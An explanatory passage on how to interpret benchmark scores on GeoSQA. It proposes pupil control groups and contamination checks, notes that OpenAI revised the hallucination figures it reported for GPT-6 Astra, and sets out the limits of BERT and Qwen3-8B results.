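Interpreting a low score also requires a control that shows the procedure can work. For GeoSQA, researchers could give good geography pupils the scenario and the same retrieved sentences, but no diagram or textbook. Pupils already know some geography, so a second group should get the scenario without the sentences. If the sentences didn't help the pupils, the search probably caused BERT's low score. If they helped the pupils a great deal but didn't help BERT, BERT's poor reading would be the better explanation.

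Claims about high scores need other checks, including the model's score when it sees only the answer options and its score on questions written after its training ended. They also need a date and an exact set-up, since reported figures can change quickly. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, had changed from 4.2% to 2% within about two hours. The figure for the previous model had also dropped, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available models' performance.

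The 2019 result shows only that BERT, trained on XNLI and given six retrieved sentences per option, did not measurably beat guessing on GeoSQA. In the 2026 result, Qwen3-8B, reasoning before it answered, got 63% of 838 GeoSQA questions right in machine-translated English, with a margin of error of about 3 points. There was no check for contamination, so it is unknown how many of those answers the model worked out for itself.
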